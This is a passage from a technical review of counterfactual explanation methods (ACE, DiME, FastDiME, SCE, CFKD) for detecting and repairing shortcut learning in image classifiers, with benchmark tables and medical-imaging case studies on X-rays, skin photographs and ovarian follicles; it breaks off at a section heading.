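The method also depends on what the other classifiers have learned. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both respond to beaches. An edit that adds a beach changes both outputs, even though the edit has nothing to do with chickens. In another example, a cow classifier relies on beaches and a beach classifier relies on cows. An edit that removes the beach then has no effect on the beach classifier, and the check misses the shortcut.

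A single run can't rule out the generator as the cause either. If the autoencoder always added a smile when it sharpened a nose, the smile classifier would respond regardless of which features the nose classifier used. Comparing two classifiers with the same autoencoder is more informative. In the test with the planted eyebrow cue, the face and the generator were the same for both classifiers, so the large rise in the relative change must come from the classifier. The test was easy, though, because the experimenters had added the eyebrow classifier that detected the change.

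The difference was much smaller for networks trained to recognize blond hair. The relative change for the male classifier was −0.052 with ordinary training and 0.025 with GroupDRO. Values this close to zero could mean that neither network used gender much, or that the autoencoder had trouble changing it.

### Running the audit on a normal model

The clearest check is to repeat the counterfactual search on a normal model, using the same images, settings and generator. If the edits darken the tag about as often as they do for the shortcut model, the generator is probably the cause.

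Both runs have to use the generator trained on the biased data, even if the normal model was trained on balanced data. Otherwise, a difference between the runs could come from the generator or the classifier. The comparison is still imperfect. If the normal model's prediction is harder to flip, the edits may have to be larger, which gives the generator more opportunity to change correlated features.

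Weng and colleagues used a similar control to test FastDiME as a detector of suspected shortcuts. They trained age classifiers on three sets of faces in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the images in one age class showed a smile. Smiling did not help predict age in the 50% set, so the classifier trained on that set could serve as a normal model. They then changed the smile in a balanced set of test images and measured how much each classifier's confidence changed.

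In this design, all three classifiers receive the same edited images. If removing a smile also smooths the skin, it does so for all of them, and a stronger response from the 100% classifier is evidence of what that classifier learned. A search for edits that flip the class produces different edits for each classifier, so the experimenter has to compare how often the cue changes in each set.

In a real audit, nobody can train a normal model for an unknown shortcut, but once an edit suggests a cue, the auditor can test it without the generator. Jeanneret and colleagues did this after ACE's edits suggested that frowning pushed one classifier toward "old" and high cheekbones pushed another toward "smiling". They photographed one person before and after frowning, and the first classifier's prediction changed from young to old. The second classifier labeled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones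 as smiling, and red makeup on the cheeks increased its confidence. They tested only a few photographs, none of which a diffusion model had altered.

### New combinations from correlated data

A diffusion model trained on correlated features can generate images that break the correlation. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, trained diffusion models on three data sets in which the correlation had no exceptions. In the simplest, ColorDSprites, the color, shape, size and orientation of a figure always went together. In the other two, the linked features were ethnicity, gender and age (UTKFace), and pale skin and an oval face (CelebA). The models still generated combinations absent from the training images, such as shapes in new colors.

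How often this happened depended on the length of training. For ColorDSprites, Scimeca and colleagues counted the new combinations with a nearly perfect classifier trained on the full data set, and distinguished three stages:

- **Burn-in:** many new combinations, but the images do not yet resemble the data.
- **Originative:** fewer new combinations, in more realistic images.
- **Exact:** the model reproduces the training data almost perfectly and new combinations become rare.

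The estimated originative stage runs from roughly 10 to 100 passes through the data for ColorDSprites, 450 to 800 for UTKFace and 1,000 to 1,200 for CelebA. Training ended at 1,200 passes, so the experiment can't show whether the CelebA model would later have stopped generating new combinations.

To test whether these images were useful, Scimeca and colleagues used a method called DiffDiv, which trained groups of 100 classifiers to fit the correlated data while disagreeing with one another on 3,000 generated images. Without the disagreement, every classifier relied mainly on color in ColorDSprites, ethnicity in UTKFace and pale skin in CelebA. With it, up to 11% of classifiers in ColorDSprites, 23% in UTKFace and 9% in CelebA relied mainly on something else.

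DiffDiv generates new images from noise rather than editing a given photograph, so it doesn't show that a counterfactual search can change one correlated feature and leave the other alone. SCE's sparse edits on Square are more direct evidence that it can, though Square's training images probably included some exceptions to the correlation. The three stages also suggest a tradeoff for audits. Longer training makes the edits more realistic but may make the generator less able to separate the shortcut from the class. One could save the diffusion model at several points in training and run the same search with each version, on both a shortcut model and a normal model, to see whether the earlier versions cause fewer false alarms.

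## Does repairing the classifier prove that its shortcut was found?

Counterfactuals that expose a shortcut can also help remove it. A photograph in which only the copyright tag has changed is a useful training example because its correct label stays the same. If retraining on such images makes the classifier more accurate on data without the planted correlation, the edits must have contained useful information. But this doesn't prove that anyone found the shortcut, since retraining can work without a person noticing the tag.

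### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, introduced this kind of repair, which they abbreviate to CFKD. They made the counterfactuals with a normalizing flow, an older type of image generator, while later versions use SCE. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the biased images.
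2. For each image, generate a counterfactual that the classifier puts in the other class.
3. Ask a teacher whether the real class feature has changed.
4. If it hasn't, add the counterfactual to the training data with the original image's label.
5. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set, and repeat if necessary.

For example, if an edit flips the classifier to "smiling" only by making the tag bolder, the edited photograph goes into the training data labeled "not smiling". Unsmiling faces with bold tags were rare in the original data, and each new one weakens the link between tag and smile. Delzer and Bender discard the counterfactuals in which the smile changed, arguing that they would mostly enlarge already large groups. The 2023 version kept them, with the new label.

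A counterfactual that barely crosses the decision boundary makes little difference as a training example, so in 2023 Bender and colleagues continued each edit until the classifier was 80% confident in the target class. This improves the training data but also takes the edit further from the smallest change that would explain the decision.

Ordinary validation images contain the same shortcut, so accuracy on them can't show when to stop the repair. CFKD instead uses feedback accuracy, the share of validation-image counterfactuals for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. In the 2023 experiments, feedback accuracy tracked accuracy on unbiased test data, while validation accuracy did not.

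### Gain as a simulated user study

In the benchmark that introduced SCE, Bender and colleagues ran CFKD with each explainer's edits and measured the gain:

Gain = (Acc_after − Acc_before) / Err_before

Both accuracies come from test data without the planted correlation, and Err_before is the error rate before the repair. If accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, CFKD has removed 30 of the 40 percentage points of error, a gain of 75%. The gain is negative if accuracy falls.

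Bender and colleagues describe this as a simulation of a human study in which a program takes the user's place. People might prefer explanations that match their expectations, such as an edited mouth, even when the classifier uses the tag. Gain is instead higher when explanations help improve the classifier. Other researchers can also repeat the experiment exactly.

But the simulated user is an oracle, a network trained on data without the planted correlation. Its task is easier than a real user's because it only has to classify the edited face, not work out what the classifier relies on. Gain therefore measures how useful counterfactuals are as training data, which may differ from how much a person would learn from them.

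### Results with 1,000 images

In their work on counterexamples, Bender and colleagues compared CFKD with six alternatives, including no repair, at a correlation of 0.96. The table gives average group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Square | Tagged faces | Blond hair | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 |
| DiffAug | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 |
| GroupDRO | 61.3 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
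| DFR | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 |
| P-ClArC | 78.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 72.1 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 |
| CFKD | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 |

DiffAug uses a diffusion model to make variations of the training images and adds them to the training set, without regard to the classifier's weaknesses. DFR retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC estimate the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalizes the network for responding to it.

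CFKD was clearly the best method on Square and the tagged faces, while RR-ClArC was narrowly the best on Camelyon17. GroupDRO, DFR and the two ClArC methods received correct labels for the planted cue. CFKD did not, but its oracle was trained on a larger data set without the planted correlation.

The 2026 reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender reports identical CFKD scores for these four sets. Both researchers also worked on the 2025 paper, so the agreement is not an independent replication. Their study covers nine data sets or versions of data sets, and CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six.

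CFKD raised accuracy in the worst group from 1.8% to 88.3% on Square, but only from 7.3% to 51.2% on the tagged faces. The repaired face classifier got almost half of its worst group wrong, so it may still have relied considerably on the tag.

Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain the labels that the other methods need by clustering heatmaps. This worked well on Square. On the tagged faces, the clusters marked 30 unsmiling photographs as having a bold tag, but only 6 of them had one. With labels from these clusters, RR-ClArC reached 57.0% on the tagged faces, compared with 68.7% with the correct labels. CFKD avoids this problem because nobody has to identify the cue. This makes it practical for repair, but a successful repair is therefore weak evidence that a person could have identified the cue.

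### Four teachers

Bender and colleagues compared four teachers on Square, using one round of CFKD and a correlation of 0.6. If the 0.6 is an ordinary correlation coefficient, the square and the background agreed in about 80% of images, so the shortcut was weaker than in the main experiment.

- **Oracle:** a network that adds a counterfactual to the training data when it disagrees with the classifier about the image's class.
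- **Human:** a person who sees each original next to its counterfactual and decides whether to add it.
- **Mask:** a program that knows where the square is and checks whether more of the change lies inside or outside it.
- **Random:** a program that decides by chance.

The oracle improved the classifier most, and the human and the mask teacher also helped. The random teacher reduced the classifier to chance performance. Bender and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not just from having more images.

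The result rules out that edited images help regardless of their labels. It doesn't show how much correctly labeled extra images would help by themselves, because random decisions add wrong labels, which harm the classifier. DiffAug is a better control for this. On the tagged faces, it raised average group accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, compared with 28.3 for CFKD. On Square, the increases were 3.8 and 43.4 points. Extra data could therefore account for a good part of the repair on the tagged faces, but for little of it on Square.

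### The same explainers, different gains

The work on counterexamples also repeats CFKD with ACE, DiME and FastDiME in place of SCE. Its results often differ from those of the earlier benchmark. The "later" columns below show gains calculated from its average group accuracies. This calculation is reasonable if the test groups are equally large, as they are in Delzer and Bender's versions of these sets. All figures are percentages.

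| Explainer | Square, benchmark | Square, later | Tagged faces, benchmark | Tagged faces, later | Camelyon17, benchmark | Camelyon17, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.8 | 57.6 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| DiME | 9.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 22.0 | −3.8 | −15.4 |
| FastDiME | −3.3 | 75.7 | 8.25 | 18.9 | 16.3 | −10.1 |
| SCE | 93.4 | 88.8 | 69.6 | 58.0 | 22.0 | 52.3 |

On the tagged faces, SCE's large lead over ACE disappears, with later accuracies of 79.6% for SCE and 79.4% for ACE. DiME (62.1%) and FastDiME (60.6%) do no better there than DiffAug, whose images are unrelated to the classifier's shortcut. On Square, FastDiME earlier made the classifier slightly worse but later reaches an accuracy of 88.1%.

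Differences in setup may have contributed. The benchmark fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18, whereas the later experiments trained one from scratch. ACE, DiME and FastDiME follow the classifier's own gradient, so a different network could well change how hard their search is. The number of counterfactuals per image may also matter. SCE made one or two in the benchmark, while Delzer and Bender describe four for CFKD. If the other explainers also had more attempts, that could have made up for ACE's low flip rate on the tagged faces.

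On Camelyon17, the link between hospital and diagnosis was weaker in the later experiments. That might explain why SCE's gain rose, but FastDiME's gain fell.

None of these differences explains the conflicting results for FastDiME on Square. Bender and Morik also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, on data in which the square and the background agreed in 98% of images. They report the same starting accuracy as the work on counterexamples (51.1%) and the same gain for SCE (88.8%), but a gain of only 8.8% for FastDiME, instead of 88.1%. The discrepancy could be due to FastDiME's settings, chance or an error in one of the tables. None of the tables gives a range over repeated runs. The 88.1% gain is therefore poor evidence that FastDiME finds the background. The results for SCE and ACE on Square are more trustworthy, since all three papers report a gain of about 90% for SCE and zero for ACE.

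### Repair without discovery

A classifier can improve a lot even if few of the edits change the planted cue. When Bender and colleagues removed SCE's sparsity steps on Square, the edits changed the background about a quarter as often as before, but the gain fell only from 93.4% to 68.7%. An auditor would have learned little about the background from most of those edits, but CFKD still removed more than two thirds of the errors.

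Gain is also a poor guide to how often a search succeeds. On the blond-hair task, Bender and Morik found that 92.0% of SCE's attempts flipped both the classifier and a distilled copy, compared with 26.5% of ACE's. The gains were much closer, at 23.4% for SCE and 19.9% for ACE.

Faint edits can also help repair a classifier. In the benchmark, ACE's edits were hard to tell from the original photographs, yet ACE repaired the later face classifier as well as SCE did. If its edits were as faint in that later test, the network learned from changes that a person would probably have missed. Even an adversarial change can enter the training data, because the oracle still labels the face as unsmiling and CFKD adds the image as "not smiling".

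In the 2023 experiments, a person may have repaired a classifier without identifying its shortcut. Bender and colleagues planted a brightness cue in a blond-hair task by making some photographs brighter and others darker, by up to 24 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The link between brightness and hair color had no exceptions. They admit that it isn't obvious what the edit changed in a counterfactual they show from this set, although the repair worked. On the same set, a human teacher did about as well as the oracle. The teacher only had to judge whether the hair color had changed, and the experiment did not test whether they could name the brightness cue.

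CFKD also raised accuracy when Bender and colleagues planted no correlation. They infer that it must have corrected other, unknown shortcuts. Alternatively, the oracle, which had learned from more data, may have passed on general knowledge of the task to a classifier trained on only 1,000 images. In either case, some of the improvement at a correlation of 0.96 may be unrelated to the planted cue. One could estimate that part by running CFKD on a normal model trained on the same number of images.

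### Counterfactuals before and after the repair

The accompanying pictures are better evidence than the accuracy figures that SCE found the shortcuts. SCE changed the background for the original Square classifier and the square for the repaired one. On the tagged faces, it changed the tag before the repair and the expression afterward. On the blond-hair task, it added or removed makeup before the repair and changed the hair color afterward.

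These comparisons partly supply the control that the SCE benchmark lacked, because a well-repaired classifier is close to a normal model. If the generator had caused the changes to the background, they should have continued after the repair. But Bender and colleagues show only selected examples, and estimating a false-alarm rate would require counting such changes over many images.

The experiments with a correlation of 1 are also evidence that CFKD found the shortcut on Square. At that setting, the training data contain no dark squares on bright backgrounds and no bright squares on dark ones. CFKD still worked, and its accuracy on Square hardly depended on the strength of the correlation. The classifier could learn about the missing combinations only from edited images, so many of the edits probably changed the background but not the square. GroupDRO and DFR can't run in this case because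 they need examples from every group.

### Plausible edits that repair nothing

A failed repair doesn't prove that the counterfactuals missed the shortcut. Delzer and Bender made an asymmetric version of Camelyon17, in which healthy patches came equally from two hospitals but 98% of cancerous patches came from one. CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

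The counterfactuals looked plausible. Some changed the structure of the cells, and others mainly changed the tint, which is the planted cue. Delzer and Bender could not work out why the repair failed, and they note that judging such images takes expert knowledge. Their version of CFKD retrained only the network's last layer, but this is unlikely to be the reason, since DFR also retrains only that layer and reached 81.8%. The edited images or the oracle's judgments of them may have caused the failure.

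### One decision per direction

Bender and Morik's disentangled diffusion autoencoders link repairing the classifier more closely to identifying its shortcut. The autoencoders edit images along a fixed set of directions, so a teacher can judge each direction once instead of every counterfactual. With CFKD, the method raised average group accuracy to 91.9% on Square and 78.3% on the blond-hair task, close to the results with SCE.

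For Square, Bender and Morik had trained the method's underlying network to output the four numbers that describe each image, including the brightness of the background. Finding the background among its directions was therefore much easier than finding an unknown cue in ordinary photographs.

In their 2026 paper on learned directions, Bender and colleagues used the same approach to repair the classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. Edits along one direction had already suggested that the classifier relied on a view down a receding track, and they used the repair to check this. They grouped the test images by whether tracks were present. One round of CFKD along that direction raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, a 21.6% reduction in error. The improvement supports their interpretation, but it is less than one percentage point. Repeating the repair along a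 direction that the classifier ignores would help to show whether the improvement is specific to the tracks.

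## Do the results hold for shortcuts in medical images?

Cues in hospital images, such as pacemakers, drains, rulers, and differences in how staff took the picture, are harder to plant and check than a copyright tag. Researchers have tested counterfactuals on artificial marks stamped on X-rays, on real devices whose link to the diagnosis they controlled, and on one cue that nobody had planted. Diffusion counterfactuals often changed the artificial mark. In most of the tests with devices, the researchers chose in advance which cue to edit, so the results show how much a classifier relies on a known cue. For the unplanted cue, the evidence is a few pictures and a rise in accuracy.

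### A black dot on chest X-rays

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) ran the earliest of these tests, without diffusion, in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They drew a black dot with a 9-pixel radius at the center of chest X-rays. They report adding it for 10% of the healthy people and 90% of the patients with pneumonia, though their group sizes work out to 78% for the patients. In a second set of X-rays, the shortcut was real medical devices, which appeared in about 91% of patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 9% of healthy people. These images came from CheXpert, a public collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays.

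For each set, they trained an ordinary classifier and one debiased with GroupDRO. They made the counterfactuals with a Cycle-GAN, which has two image generators. One turns X-rays of sick patients into healthy-looking ones, and the other does the reverse. During training, other networks check whether the results look like real X-rays of the target kind, and the classifier checks their class.

For the ordinary classifier, the edits to sick patients' X-rays changed the dot, and an edit to a healthy person's X-ray enlarged it. For the debiased classifier, the edits left the dot almost unchanged and darkened regions of the lungs, where pneumonia shows up as brightness. The device set gave a similar result. To measure this, Kumar and colleagues trained a separate network d to detect the cue and computed a "spurious correlation latching score":

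SCLS = |d(x) − d(x̃)|

The score is near 1 if the edit adds or removes the cue and near 0 if it leaves the cue alone. On the dot set, it averaged 0.80 for the ordinary classifier and 0.12 for the debiased one. On the device set, the averages were 0.76 and 0.22. The device detector was less reliable than the dot detector (AUC 0.82, compared with 1.0), so some of the 0.22 may be due to detector error.

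The low scores for the debiased classifiers suggest that the method raises few false alarms. Most real healthy X-rays had no dot, so the Cycle-GAN's training favored erasing dots for either classifier. But the edits mostly kept the dots when the classifier had learned not to rely on them.

### Steering a diffusion counterfactual away from the dot

Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoDEx*, moved the experiment to a diffusion model similar to DiME. They drew the same dot on CheXpert images, with pleural effusion as the disease, and also made a set with real devices. Their method adds a detector of the cue to the guidance:

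L = λ_c·L_class + λ_d·L_det + λ_p·L_perc

The first term pushes the image toward the target class, the second penalizes edits that change the detector's output, and the third keeps the image close to the original. The λs are weights. If the classifier's gradient points toward erasing the dot, the detector's gradient counteracts it.

Without the detector, the method generates ordinary diffusion counterfactuals, so it is a useful test of recovery. The table compares its scores with the Cycle-GAN's.

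| Classifier and method | Generator | SCLS, dot | SCLS, devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier (Kumar and colleagues) | Cycle-GAN | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Debiased classifier (Kumar and colleagues) | Cycle-GAN | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary classifier, no detector (Fathi and colleagues) | Diffusion | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary classifier, with detector (Fathi and colleagues) | Diffusion | 0.06 | 0.07 |

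The diffusion edits exposed the dot about as well as the Cycle-GAN did. They changed the devices much less, but this may accurately reflect the classifier, which seems to have relied on devices only a little. It recognized effusion in 92.7% of patients with a device and 75.2% of those without. On the dot set, the corresponding figures with and without the dot were 97% and 2.2%, so that classifier depended almost entirely on the dot.

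The low scores in the last row mean something different from the debiased classifier's low scores. With the detector, the edits flipped the dot classifier's decision every time but nearly always preserved the dot, so they hid the cue that the classifier mainly used. Fathi and colleagues want counterfactuals that show the disease, which may help a doctor or provide training images but would mislead an auditor. They also didn't test the edits on a second network, so some of the flips could be adversarial.

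Adding 200 of these edited images to the training data raised accuracy on healthy X-rays with a dot from 8% to 53.1%, but accuracy on effusion X-rays without a dot rose only from 2.2% to 12.1%. The first increase is weak evidence that the edits to the lungs were good, because healthy-labeled images with a dot weaken the shortcut even if those edits are poor.

The method works only for a cue that someone has already identified, because the detector must be trained on images labeled as having or lacking that cue. Fathi and colleagues also warn that the detector may block only some of the cues when there are several.

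### Pacemakers, drains and rulers

The FastDiME pipeline also requires a named cue, so it can't discover an unknown one, but it is designed to measure reliance on that cue. Weng and colleagues tested it on medical images in the same way as on smiling faces:

1. Train three diagnostic classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images show the device.
2. Train a separate network to recognize the device, and use it to guide FastDiME.
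3. In a balanced set of test images, remove the device where it is present and add it where it is absent.
4. Run each diagnostic classifier on the original and edited images, and compare its confidence in the disease.

They report the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, and the average signed change for removals and additions separately:

MAD = (1/N) · Σ |f(x_i) − f(x̃_i)|

MD = (1/N) · Σ [f(x_i) − f(x̃_i)]

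They applied this to pacemakers in CheXpert, chest drains in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and rulers in ISIC, a collection of skin photographs. In the table, the sign of MD is reversed for added cues, so a positive number means the classifier became more confident.

| Diagnosis and cue | Diseased training images with the cue | AUC, same link as in training | AUC, balanced test | MAD | Drop after removing the cue | Rise after adding the cue |
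|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
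| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

In all three sets, the changes grow with the strength of the planted link. The 50% rows serve as a control. Editing pacemakers changed the 50% classifier's confidence by 0.12 on average, even though pacemakers had not helped it predict the disease. The signed changes were close to zero, so the edits probably disturbed the classifier in no consistent direction. The signed changes are therefore better evidence of reliance than MAD.

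The chest drain results show why an auditor should test both adding and removing a feature. The most biased classifier clearly relied on drains, since its AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 when drains were no longer linked to disease. Yet removing a drain lowered its confidence by only 0.04, while adding one raised it by 0.22. Removal may have had little effect because FastDiME left traces of the drains, or because some drain labels were wrong. The annotations covered only diseased patients, so Weng and colleagues used a network to predict which other X-rays showed a drain.

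The generator might also shrink an enlarged heart when it removes a pacemaker. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by masking the edits and by using only images of diseased patients to train the network that recognizes the device.

Editing one device at a time can also separate cues that occur together. Suppose X-rays with pacemakers usually carry a certain text marker. Comparing accuracy on images with and without pacemakers can't show which of the two the classifier uses, but removing only the pacemaker can.

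### Later tests on X-rays

Newer generators have made such edits faster and sharper. *MedDiME* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edits a compressed version of the image, which lets it work at 512 by 512 pixels about four times as fast as FastDiME. The researchers tested removing pacemakers but not adding them, because diffusion models still have trouble drawing realistic ones. They measured the quality of the edits but didn't test whether a diagnostic classifier relies on pacemakers or rulers. MedDiME's guiding classifier has to work on compressed images, so the method can't directly explain an existing classifier that takes ordinary ones. It could still replace FastDiME in the pipeline, where the guiding classifier only has to recognize the device.

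*PRISM* (2025) removes devices from X-rays with a text-prompted diffusion model. The classifier-guided GAN it uses for comparison failed to remove them properly, so an auditor with only the GAN might have wrongly concluded that a classifier ignores devices.

The most detailed recent test is in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026). Its cue is the X-ray view, which affects the whole image. Patients usually stand for a posterior–anterior (PA) X-ray, but those too ill to stand may have an anterior–posterior (AP) one lying down. Xing and colleagues selected NIH images so that the view predicted pleural effusion at ten different strengths, and trained classifiers at each. They then used RadCF, their flow-matching generator, to change the view of every test image.

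Changing the view flipped 11% of the effusion predictions when the link between view and effusion was weakest, and 47% when it was strongest. The control changes, which were small shifts, mirroring and color changes, had about the same effect at every strength. On real test images with the same bias as the training data, AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the shortcut.

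Even in the weakest setting, which Xing and colleagues describe as having no bias, effusion was more common in PA images (17.9%) than in AP images (9.9%), so some of the 11% may reflect real reliance on the view. The edits also did not perfectly isolate the view. In a separate evaluation of RadCF, a network that makes some mistakes classified effusion status as unchanged in only 72.6% of images after a change of view. Neither problem readily explains why the flips became so much more common as the link grew stronger.

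Measurements that depend on a judging network can vary widely with the choice of network. Xing and colleagues used six public networks to judge the same edits, meant to add or remove an effusion. The share judged successful ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%. The ranking of the generators hardly changed, so comparisons between generators are more trustworthy than any single success rate. The same caution applies to SCLS, which also depends on a detector.

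### A cue nobody planted

The clearest example of a shortcut that no one planted comes from a test of whether chemicals harm egg cell development in rats. Researchers count the follicles, which contain the egg cells, in microscope images of ovaries. A primordial follicle has a single flat layer of granulosa cells around the egg cell, while a growing follicle has at least one more layer. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, so a classifier can do well by relying on size instead of the granulosa cells.

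Bender and colleagues collected 1,507 images:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| **Primordial** | 776 | 155 |
| **Growing** | 117 | 459 |

A classifier that used only size would get 82% of these images right, but its average group accuracy would be 50%. The trained network's average was 65.9%, so it probably used some information about the cells as well.

Before repair, SCE's counterfactuals changed the size of the follicle. After repair with CFKD, they changed the inner granulosa cells, and average group accuracy rose to 83.9%. The best alternative, RR-ClArC, reached 79.8%. DiffAug left accuracy at 65.9%, so extra images alone probably don't explain the improvement.

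The pictures suggest that SCE can expose size as a cue, even though size is not an added mark or confined to one place. But the evidence is again a few selected examples, and Bender and colleagues had already identified size as a problem in preliminary analyses, so the counterfactuals confirmed an existing suspicion. A direct check would be to magnify images of primordial follicles and measure how often the original network reclassifies them as growing.

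### Cues that the disease causes

A black dot has nothing to do with pneumonia, but many medical cues are related to the disease. Follicles get larger as they develop, and doctors insert chest drains to treat collapsed lungs. A classifier that relies on the drain can classify treated patients correctly and still miss the untreated ones, who most need a diagnosis.

Such cues make it harder to say what a good counterfactual should change. Xing and colleagues used a simple causal diagram in which effusion makes patients less mobile, and less mobile patients more often have an AP X-ray. Under this diagram, an edit that removes the effusion may also need to change the view to PA. They edited 1,500 images in two ways, keeping the original view or using the view predicted from the diagram. The predicted view differed from the original in 307 images, and in those cases both kinds of edit changed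 the effusion equally well. Keeping the view fixed is more informative for an audit because it isolates the effusion.

Their planted link also ran in the opposite direction to the one in the diagram. They paired effusion with the PA view, although they expect sicker patients to have AP X-rays. This makes the planted cue easier to separate from the illness, but it leaves out the harder case, in which effusion is paired with the AP view.

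*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* finds the image evidence that a classifier already uses for positive predictions and transfers it to another image, without using a generator. A learned association between illness and treatment therefore can't add a second change to the image. The result may look less realistic, but the paper argues that realism matters less in an audit than showing what the classifier treats as disease.

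### Several cues, and cues that need an expert

Tests with planted shortcuts usually contain one main cue, while a hospital classifier may combine many. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used a text-guided diffusion model to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays, then ran four existing classifiers on the edited images. Adding one disease also raised the classifiers' scores for other diseases. Even in the least affected classifier, an added lung mass raised the scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use one disease as a shortcut for another.

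Radiologists' readings of the edited images complicate this conclusion. They found an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other diseases, although the generator had not been asked to add one. For fluid in the lungs, they found one in 92% of the images, which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes such fluid. A classifier that gave these images a higher score for an enlarged heart may therefore have been right. Without the readings, the generator's additions could have been mistaken for the classifiers' shortcuts.

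But experts can't settle every case. The radiologists disagreed about whether edits had added emphysema or small lung nodules, and Cooke and colleagues dropped both from the later experiments. They also warn that edited images may contain changes too subtle for a reader to see. A person without medical training could see that an edit had enlarged a follicle, but would need to know that the layers of cells define its stage before calling size a shortcut.

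## How well do people find a planted shortcut from saliency maps?

To justify their extra computation in an audit, counterfactuals should help people find shortcuts they would miss with saliency maps. The evidence on how well people do with saliency maps is mixed. The maps clearly helped people understand a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. They helped much less when people had to decide whether to deploy a dog-breed classifier that might rely on a cue they hadn't been told about. In most of the studies, people were asked to predict the classifier's answers or decide whether it was fit for use, rather than to name the cue.

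### Measures for known and unknown cues

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set, they planted the hospital tag, the stripes or the blurred background in a single class. They checked how much each model relied on the shortcut using the spurious score, then compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for two identical images.

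Here S is that similarity, E_s and E_n are the heatmaps of the shortcut model and the normal model, x is an image without the cue, and x⁺ is the same image with it:

Known cue (K-SSD) = S( E_s(x⁺), ideal map )

Unknown cue (CCM) = S( E_s(x), E_n(x) )

False alarm (FAM) = S( E_n(x⁺), E_s(x⁺) )

The ideal map highlights only the cue. A high K-SSD is good, but high values of the other two measures are bad. CCM, the "cause-for-concern measure", applies when the auditor has only images without the cue. If the shortcut model's heatmaps for those images look like a normal model's, the auditor gets no warning of the shortcut from them.

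The table gives the scores for four common saliency methods on hand X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

| Cue | Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | K-SSD (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | CCM (low is good) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
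| | FAM (low is good) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur | K-SSD (high is good) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| | CCM (low is good) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| | FAM (low is good) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image, and the results for the stripes were similar. None of them did well with the blur, even on blurred images. Guided Backprop was the best method for a known tag and the worst on the other two measures, probably because its heatmaps look much the same whatever the model has learned.

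FAM is hard to interpret on its own, because two heatmaps can resemble each other simply by both highlighting the hand. The FAM-GT variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal map of the cue. For the tag on hand X-rays, FAM-GT ranged from 0.46 to 0.61, not far below the shortcut model's scores. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient produced heatmaps for the normal model that were closer to the ideal tag-only map (0.76) than those for the shortcut model (0.71), so a heatmap that highlights a tag is weak evidence that the model uses it.

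*Feature salience* (2026) found the same problem with a translucent watermark on photographs. Five saliency methods highlighted the watermark whether the training data had linked it to the class, included it equally in both classes or left it out. Even baselines that don't depend on the model gave the watermark more weight when it was present. The heatmaps seem to pick up the watermark's sharp edges and strong contrast regardless of what the model learned.

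Adebayo and colleagues conclude from CCM that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag. By their rule of thumb, though, the two models' heatmaps on untagged X-rays were only weakly similar for three of the four methods (0.35 to 0.39), so they looked different. But an auditor can't make that comparison with only one model. The difference also may not come from the tag, since two normal models with different starting weights might differ as much.

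### Two hundred people and a dog-breed classifier

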